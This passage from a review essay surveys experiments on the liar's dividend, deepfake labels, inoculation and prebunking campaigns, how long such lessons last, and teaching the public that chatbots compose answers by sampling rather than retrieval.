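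Among people who read about the scandal, both versions of the lie raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lie also persuaded independents and supporters of the other party, and it worked better than an apology or silence. Among people who watched a video of the scandal, calling the video a deepfake made no significant difference in three of four comparisons. The exception was the version that blamed opponents, in the November 2022 experiment.

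Between the two rounds of video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of software that fabricates video fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. Wider awareness of deepfakes may have made the lie more believable, as the theory of the liar's dividend would predict. But the later experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high, and used a different pool of participants. Schiff and colleagues couldn't determine which difference mattered. Synthetic video has also improved a lot since 2022, so the finding that such claims do little to discredit video may no longer hold.

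These experiments don't show that public education feeds the liar's dividend, because nobody in them was warned about deepfakes before reading the politician's lie. The results are also somewhat reassuring. The false claims generally didn't lower trust in the media, and their effect on belief in the scandal depended on the wording of the question. With the clearest wording, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain.

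Sudan's civil war provides a case outside the laboratory. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) coded the most-liked replies to posts on X. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a genuine leaked conversation as AI-generated. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers into civilians' homes. Fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated.

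People seemed to judge both cases well. Of 106 replies to the fake recording, 82.1% expressed distrust, as did 91.4% of 105 replies to Ardol's false claim. But their reasons were often weak. Among the reasons Mohamed coded for distrusting the fake recording, 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives and only 10.3% concerned AI. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording as real and defended what al-Burhan seemed to say in it. Someone who judges a recording by the presenter's reputation will reject a genuine one just as readily if they distrust the person sharing it.

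Replies to Ardol contained more technical reasoning. The most common objection (35.2%) was that AI couldn't yet produce a conversation with overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it depends entirely on the limits of the software at the time, so a person who still relies on it will eventually accept a fake.

Comments are a crude measure of belief, because people who reply to political posts are not typical and Mohamed counted distrust of either the recording or the story around it. Still, the replies suggest that political loyalty can produce selective doubt without a warning.

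### Caution or discernment

Inoculation games may have the same problem as Geissler's image game, which in one study made players more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from photographs. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments on inoculation games with signal-detection methods and found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true news from fake.

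A 2024 trial by Pennycook and colleagues found that inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy. Making people more cautious has a downside, because they already doubt true news more than they believe false news, according to a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, also based on signal detection, found that inoculation does improve discrimination. A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun, a New Hampshire newspaper, reports that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. But people can get better at detecting fakes and also doubt genuine videos more, as some of the image lessons showed, so studies defending inoculation need to measure belief in true material as well.

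In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Fear, conspiracy theories and fabrication tended to occur together. They then wrote a briefing on these strategies, how common they are and how they combine, aiming to improve people's judgement without making them cynical.

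On 7 and 8 July 2026 they tested the briefing on American adults, having registered their plan and a target of 750 participants beforehand. They randomly assigned people to five groups:

- no briefing
- a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false
- an accuracy prompt
- the strategies, with three practice claims and feedback
- the full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder

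Each person rated the believability of seven true and thirteen false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The main measure was the gap between their average ratings of true and false claims.

| Briefing | People analysed | Finished the survey | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 92% | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 155 | 92% | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
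| Accuracy prompt | 154 | 93% | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Strategies only | 140 | 83% | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Full briefing | 145 | 86% | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .39 after correction for multiple tests). By the formula used earlier for the Estonian experiment, reliably detecting an effect of this size (0.15 standard deviations) would take about 700 people per group, and this study had about 150.

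Belief in true claims hardly moved, which is the basis for the title's "without breeding cynicism". This is the best evidence so far that people can learn about deception without becoming suspicious of everything. However, the 95% confidence interval for the full briefing's effect on belief in true claims runs from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.22, and the estimated fall in belief in false claims was 0.23. The data therefore can't exclude a fall in belief in true claims about as large as the fall in belief in false ones.

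The paper's main positive result is that the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that participants said they hadn't known well, but made almost no difference (0.04) on familiar topics. A planned test found that familiarity changed the effects of the briefings (p = .0004), but it covers all five groups at once, so it doesn't establish that the full briefing in particular works better on unfamiliar claims. Participants also rated their familiarity after reading the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced those ratings.

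Of the 91 people who left after random assignment, 74 left before rating a single claim, mostly from the two groups with the long strategy briefings. Those who stayed may have been more patient, and patient people may judge claims better. To check how much this could matter, Guo, Ye and colleagues assumed that everyone who finished the full briefing would also have finished without one. They then removed ten people from the comparison group to match the dropout, once taking the highest scorers and once the lowest. The effect ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, so uneven dropout alone can't reverse it. With sampling error included, the range widens to −0.28 to 0.76.

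The result on a second measure was fragile. The full briefing raised the chance that a person would rate a random true claim above a random false one from 76% to 80%, a barely significant difference (p = .047). Before the researchers excluded three people who had entered through a leaked survey link, the p-value was .20. The researchers also never ran the attention check they had registered.

The choice of claims also favours the briefing, which gets little discussion in the paper. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, and for four fifths of the pool the researchers prompted it with their own list of strategies or with data on how false claims use them. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing therefore taught people to recognise features that the researchers had helped to put into most of the false claims. Those strategies do come from real misinformation, but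 plainly worded lies would be a harder test.

The reminder that persuasive style isn't proof of falsehood may be the most useful idea for a lesson. The researchers ran the same test on language models simulating American survey respondents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strategies alone lowered belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and left belief in false claims it had no information about at 4.38. Adding the reminder raised belief in true claims to 5.40 and lowered belief in those false claims to 3.44. The strategies alone didn't lower people's belief in true claims, so the reminder may matter less for them.

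### Fakes that carry a label

A warning about a specific video avoids general doubt if the warning is correct and people act on it. European Union law takes this approach by requiring those who publish deepfakes to disclose them.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested a label stating that the next video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In their second experiment, people who saw the fake bribery confession without a label rated Carter's guilt at 2.14, and people who saw it with the label rated it at 0.62. A control group, who heard noise over the incriminating words, rated it at −0.29. The label therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the label and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

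*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026) provides the newest evidence, from two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then saw a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A label saying that the content was likely to be false reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but belief stayed well above the level among people who had seen no video. The researchers also tried a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the label and the voiceover removed only about half of the deepfake's effect on belief.

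Spearing and colleagues explain this with the theory of the continued influence of misinformation. People build a mental model of an event, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. If they are told that the politician wasn't driving but not who was, they keep believing it was the politician. This suggests that a label would work better if it came with a true account of what happened.

The participants may have been responding reasonably. The label in the British experiments said only that the content was "likely to be false", so someone who kept a slight suspicion was taking it literally. Both sets of experiments also used fictional people, so there were no facts about Carter for participants to get right. A participant may have treated the confession as part of the story, as filmgoers treat a murder on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out.

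Other studies have mixed results. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants accurately remembered which statements came from labelled deepfakes. But people can remember that a confession was fake and still think worse of the man shown making it. Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found that fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations and that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes an American and Dutch study in which fact-checks also repaired only part of the harm, though most of the harm faded within a week. Full explanations may work better than labels. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers used homemade deepfakes to plant false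 memories of political scandals. After a thorough debriefing, they found no lasting change in the participants' beliefs or memories.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that labels don't help people see a video's flaws for themselves, so labels also depend on trust in whoever applies them. A false label can also make people doubt genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake label on the genuine bribery video, average belief in Carter's guilt was 1.29, compared with 2.18 for people who saw the same video without a label. An official gains more from getting a true recording labelled as fake than from denying it.

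### Would an explanation do less harm than an alarm?

A lesson on how models generate might avoid some of this harm, because it can teach people which evidence they can still trust. A generator can produce a realistic clip of any speech, but it can't put a debate that never took place into a broadcaster's archive, or the same remarks into the notebooks of ten reporters who were in the room. A viewer who understands this can check the Romney clip against such records, whereas the warning in Ternovski's experiment gave viewers no way to confirm it.

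However, "a model can produce a convincing video of anything" is nearly the message that made people doubt Romney, so a lesson that says only this may do the same damage, even in a calmer tone. In the earlier experiments, Geissler's paragraph on image generators lowered people's recognition of real photographs by about 3 points at most, and Chen's video on next-word prediction didn't make people reject consistent answers. But people rejected good advice more often after reading the Estonian text, which included a warning. These results suggest that the warning does more harm than the explanation, but the studies differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

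Nobody seems to have tested the two against each other on genuine evidence. Komissarov argues that students need guided experience of AI failures, with practice in deciding when to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. Komissarov also says that using inoculation theory for this purpose has not been tested empirically.

An experiment could give one group the warning that Ternovski used, a second a short account of how generators work, a third that account plus practice in finding outside evidence, and a fourth nothing. Everyone would then judge genuine and fabricated recordings, some of which they could confirm elsewhere. Researchers would need about 330 people per group to detect a 10-point rise in the share who call a genuine clip fake, as the Romney experiment found, and about 1,300 per group to detect a 5-point rise. If the explanation works as its supporters hope, people who receive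 it should doubt an isolated clip about as much as the warned group does, but believe the Romney clip once they find the rest of the debate.

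## Do the effects last, and do they hold outside experiments?

Researchers have tested nearly every lesson about chatbots within an hour or so, on people who knew they were in a study. To be useful, a lesson must still work weeks later, when people are busy with a task and not thinking about what they were taught. The best evidence on this comes from the neighbouring field of prebunking, where several teams have retested people days, weeks or months later.

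### Election rumours, two weeks on

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 4,293 American registered voters. One group read a short prebunking article, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written using government facts on election security, and the other read about remote work. Everyone then read a Breitbart article that promoted one of five false claims about elections, such as that hackers had broken into voting technology. They rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the rumour was true and that the country's ballots would be counted accurately. Between 7 and 19 days later, 3,520 of them answered again.

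*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment by the same team, run around the election. The experiment began with 5,432 voters, and 4,385 of them returned after the result was known. This time GPT-4o supplied the prebunking, and nine in ten people got it in conversation with a chatbot.

| Effect of prebunking, in points out of 10 | Immediately | At follow-up |
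|---|---|---|
| First experiment: belief in the rumour | −0.55 | −0.17 |
| First experiment: confidence in the national count | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Second experiment: belief in the rumour | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Second experiment: belief in rumours on another topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Second experiment: confidence in the national count | +0.16 | +0.08 |

Belief in the rumours was still significantly lower at both follow-ups, but less than a third of the first experiment's effect remained. The paper's draft emphasizes that the effect persisted, while the abstract of the journal version, reprinted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, also says that it weakened.

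The gap between the groups can shrink even if nobody forgets the lesson. Right after voters read the articles in the first experiment, belief in the rumour had risen from 4.89 to 5.32 among those without prebunking and had barely changed among those with it (4.85 to 4.78). Prebunking had therefore mostly prevented a rise in belief. If the voters without prebunking forgot the Breitbart article over the next two weeks, their belief would drift back down and the gap would shrink.

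The gain in confidence in the count was no longer detectable at either follow-up. The election result could explain this in the second experiment, because Donald Trump won between the two interviews and the difference in confidence between Republicans and Democrats changed by about a point, roughly six times the effect of the prebunking. But the gain had also faded in August, before anyone had voted. Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts may be enough to counter a particular rumour but not to change a broader attitude. Refutation texts similarly improved beliefs but hardly changed attitudes. If lessons on chatbots work this way, people could still know that chatbots invent references after their general trust has returned to its old level.

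The result for rumours on another topic is more encouraging. People whose prebunking dealt with errors in voter rolls also became less confident in rumours about non-citizens voting, and vice versa, and this effect hardly faded. It may have been larger than the effect on the prebunked topic because nobody had just read articles promoting rumours about the other one. But both topics concern fraud in American elections, so the protection only had to extend to a similar subject.

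### Memory and booster sessions

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested how fast prebunking wears off and why in five experiments with 11,759 people. One experiment used a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, one used the game *Bad News*, and three used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants had a booster session after eight to ten days. The table gives effects in standard deviations, relative to people who had no prebunking.

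| Treatment | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days. If it had kept halving at that rate, about 0.07 would have been left on day 29, but the measured effect was 0.28. Most of the loss seems to come early, as it does when people forget lists of words, so a test on the day of the lesson overstates the lasting benefit by a lot, and a test a week later by much less. The paper's abstract says the videos can work for a month, but its discussion says their effect lost significance within two weeks. The last experiment, with 2,220 people, supports the abstract.

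Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory best explains how long the protection lasts. People who remembered more of the material resisted misinformation better, and every booster that reviewed the content improved scores on a memory quiz. But better memory didn't reliably bring better protection. A second game raised memory by 0.54 standard deviations over a single game but gave no detectable protection after a month. Repeating the video raised memory by 0.33 but left protection almost unchanged (0.25, against 0.23 without a booster). A different video that only reviewed how to recognise emotional language raised memory slightly less, by 0.27, but raised protection to 0.44. So it seems to matter which part of a lesson people remember. A booster for a lesson on chatbots should probably rehearse deciding which answers to check, rather than repeat the general argument for being careful.

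It is still unclear what role motivation plays. One booster reminded people of the threat of misinformation without repeating the technique, and it did little for protection (0.26). But it didn't make people feel more motivated, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of extra motivation.

The text's effect may have lasted better than the game's because the text was about one claim, which people could easily recognise when it came up again, whereas the game taught six manipulation techniques that could appear in any story. A lesson on chatbots can also be specific or general. "Chatbots invent references" is easy to remember but covers only references, while "Chatbots compose their answers from learned probabilities" covers every kind of fabrication, but people may not think of it when they need it.

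### Three ways to lose a lesson

If scores drop after a month, people may have forgotten what they learned, may no longer care enough to use it, or may remember it but still act on their old idea, just as people who know that bubbles have weight still hesitate over it. Each cause needs a different remedy and would produce different data.

| | Forgot the lesson | Lost motivation | Went back to the old idea |
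|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on what the lesson said | Scores fall | Scores hold | Scores hold |
| Predicting what a chatbot will do in a new case | Falls towards the level of people who had no lesson | Good when people make an effort | Answers fit a lookup, especially under time pressure |
| Checking answers without a prompt | Falls | Falls | Falls most where an answer looks like a record |
| What should bring it back | Going over the content | A reward, or higher stakes | Practice on cases where the lookup idea fails |

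A follow-up that only repeats the original quiz would detect forgetting but miss the other two. A learner could choose "next word" correctly a year later and still cite a nonexistent case in a court filing. Many people who forgot the lesson would also return to the lookup belief because it seems most natural, so a rise in "database" answers doesn't by itself show which of the three has happened. Researchers need to give the quiz to the same people whose behaviour they measure. They also need a comparison group, because people who had no lesson may learn from the news or their own bad experiences in the meantime.

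No data on long-term retention seem to exist for lessons on how chatbots work. The longest delay in any published trial of these lessons appears to be the two days between the French school workshop and its test. Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies of retention. No 2026 trial with a delay of weeks or months has turned up, though one that is unpublished or in a local education report could easily have been missed. The paragraph on how image generators work did get a two-week follow-up, but the paragraph had made no significant difference initially.

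Cost is probably part of the reason. Suppose a lesson reduces over-reliance by 0.25 standard deviations on the day, and 38% of that effect remains after a month, as with the climate text. By the formula used earlier for the Estonian experiment, detecting the remaining 0.095 standard deviations would take about 1,740 people per group. If 82% of participants return, as in the first election experiment, researchers would have to recruit more than 2,100 per group, compared with 36 people in the whole Estonian experiment.

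### From the quiz to the test

Even a lesson that people remember may help only with questions like the ones it used. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, found signs of this in a US Navy programme that trained people to operate robots. Two groups of 13 trainees took six units on using AI, with topics such as data quality and how to tell when a system is failing. Their scores rose clearly on the unit quizzes but did not rise significantly on general tests of AI literacy in either group, and the second group's scores fell on questions about handling data.

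The quizzes were easy to improve on because trainees answered identical questions before and after each unit. The general tests also had faults. The first group's test, developed by other researchers, included a question that assumed people could recognise an AI by its failure to understand irony. The groups were tiny, and a statistical test on 13 people has a good chance of detecting only gains of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The paper gives the number of people in the first group who took the final test as three in the text but 12 in a table. The training also left out its unit on language models, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether people can be taught that these models sample.

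Its most useful result is about how to measure learning. For the second group, the researchers wrote questions about realistic situations, such as what happens to a model that predicts landing-gear failures when engineers' reports contain only vague labels like "mechanical issue". Scores on these questions correlated more strongly with success at training an image-recognition model for a robot (0.61) than scores on the general test did (0.43). Only ten people completed every measure, and nobody took the situational questions before the training, so the scores may reflect skills that trainees already had. But the questions resemble the prediction questions that would best show whether someone understands sampling.

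Self-ratings have the opposite weakness of rising too easily. After the 15-minute tutorial in which people role-played a language model, Fan and colleagues found higher ratings on several items, including one about choosing a useful tool to program an AI, which the tutorial is unlikely to have taught.

The French workshop did better on transfer. Its prompting exercises covered different subjects from the test's science problems, so pupils applied a habit to new material. However, Clerc and colleagues did not teach or test checking facts against outside sources, which is the skill most useful against invented references.

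### Trials on social media

Prebunking videos have had far larger trials outside the laboratory than any lesson on chatbots. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran two such videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, some viewers answered a single question, which asked which of four options was the manipulation technique used in a headline. One headline claimed that the country had to choose between better schools and fighting street crime. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who hadn't seen a video.

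Viewers did slightly better. The overall effect (h = 0.09) amounts to at most four or five more correct answers per hundred people, and it was just below the smallest effect the researchers had said beforehand would interest them. In the laboratory, the same two videos had improved recognition by 0.49 and 0.68 standard deviations. People who watch an advertisement while waiting for something else presumably pay less attention than paid participants. The question tested only whether people could name a technique when asked. Nobody could tell whether they went on to avoid misleading videos, because YouTube doesn't release data on what people watch.

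*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial on Instagram, reports a much larger and longer-lasting effect. The researchers showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, then polled some of them on a made-up headline.

| Correctly identified the manipulation | Saw the video | Comparison group |
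|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days later | 59.6% (of 403) | 38.2% (of 403) |
| Five months later | 66.4% (of 244) | 44.0% (of 432) |

A 22-point advantage after five months would be remarkable for a 19-second video, but the steady gap is suspicious. The gap should shrink as people forget the lesson, whereas it would stay steady if the two groups differed from the start, and they may have. Only people who watched at least half of the advertisement could enter the treated group, so they were probably more attentive or more interested than the others. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge this, and that Instagram doesn't allow proper random assignment. The poll also had only one question with two options, about 1% of users answered it, and the follow-up probably reached different people. Part of the advantage is likely to be real, but we can't tell from the trial how much, or how long it lasts.

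Recognising a technique is only useful if it changes what people do. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people who can spot emotional manipulation when asked also notice it unprompted and turn away from it, and found that the benefit was limited.

The only study here that tried to measure real sharing was undermined by a technical failure. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 accounts on Twitter, now X, with either a prebunking video or a video about children's learning, and tracked what the users posted. In the first of two campaigns, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites. But the platform blurred the targeting to protect privacy, and the researchers estimate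 that only about 7.5% of the accounts saw their assigned video.

That dilution would have hidden even a good result. If the video made those who saw it share 10% fewer unreliable links, the drop averaged over the whole group would be 0.75%. Each group posted about 39,000 unreliable links, and counts of that size differ by about 0.7% through chance alone. The trial therefore doesn't show that prebunking fails to change behaviour. When the researchers compared the hours just before and after the campaign, different time windows gave significant effects in opposite directions, which shows how easily a field trial can produce a false success.

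### School programmes and daily use

National programmes may do better than a single lesson because they can repeat the teaching. Estonia's AI Leap, which began in September 2025, gives upper secondary pupils access to chatbots and trains their teachers to use them. The European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for AI literacy in May 2025 and planned the final version for 2026. The draft includes the idea that generative AI produces probable outputs, and the skill of deciding whether to accept, revise or reject them. The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, its international test of 15-year-olds.

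None of this is evidence about behaviour yet. A framework only lists what pupils should learn. PISA will compare countries at one point in time, so it can show that pupils in one place judge AI output better, but not which lessons made the difference. In Estonia the lessons come together with the chatbots, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of teaching with the effect of regular use. The Estonian pupils who rejected too much good advice took their test before the programme started, so their results don't measure its effect.

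Some courses for the public teach the distinction between sampling and retrieval directly. Komissarov, who teaches two online courses on using AI, describes a model's answers as "plausible text production, not truth retrieval" and uses television static to explain image generation. Learners also sort tasks by risk, from birthday poems to contract clauses. Komissarov says students start out accepting everything, become frustrated after an AI error has caused them problems, and then learn to trust AI for some tasks and not others. These are a teacher's informal observations without a comparison group, and students who use chatbots every week might go through the same stages without a course.

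Daily use could also undo a lesson. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot ten questions a day, and 30 of the roughly 300 answers in a month are wrong, but the pupil notices only five of the errors. From experience, the pupil would put the error rate below 2%, when it is really 10%. Daily use would keep reinforcing that impression, while the teacher gave the true figure only once. In the four-week MIT study of headlines, about a fifth of the participants drifted towards accepting the chatbot's view, which suggests that such habits can form within a month. Daily use can also reinforce the lesson, much as a booster session would, when someone looks up a reference and finds that it doesn't exist. But this will mostly happen to people who were already acting on the lesson, because only people who check their references find the invented ones.
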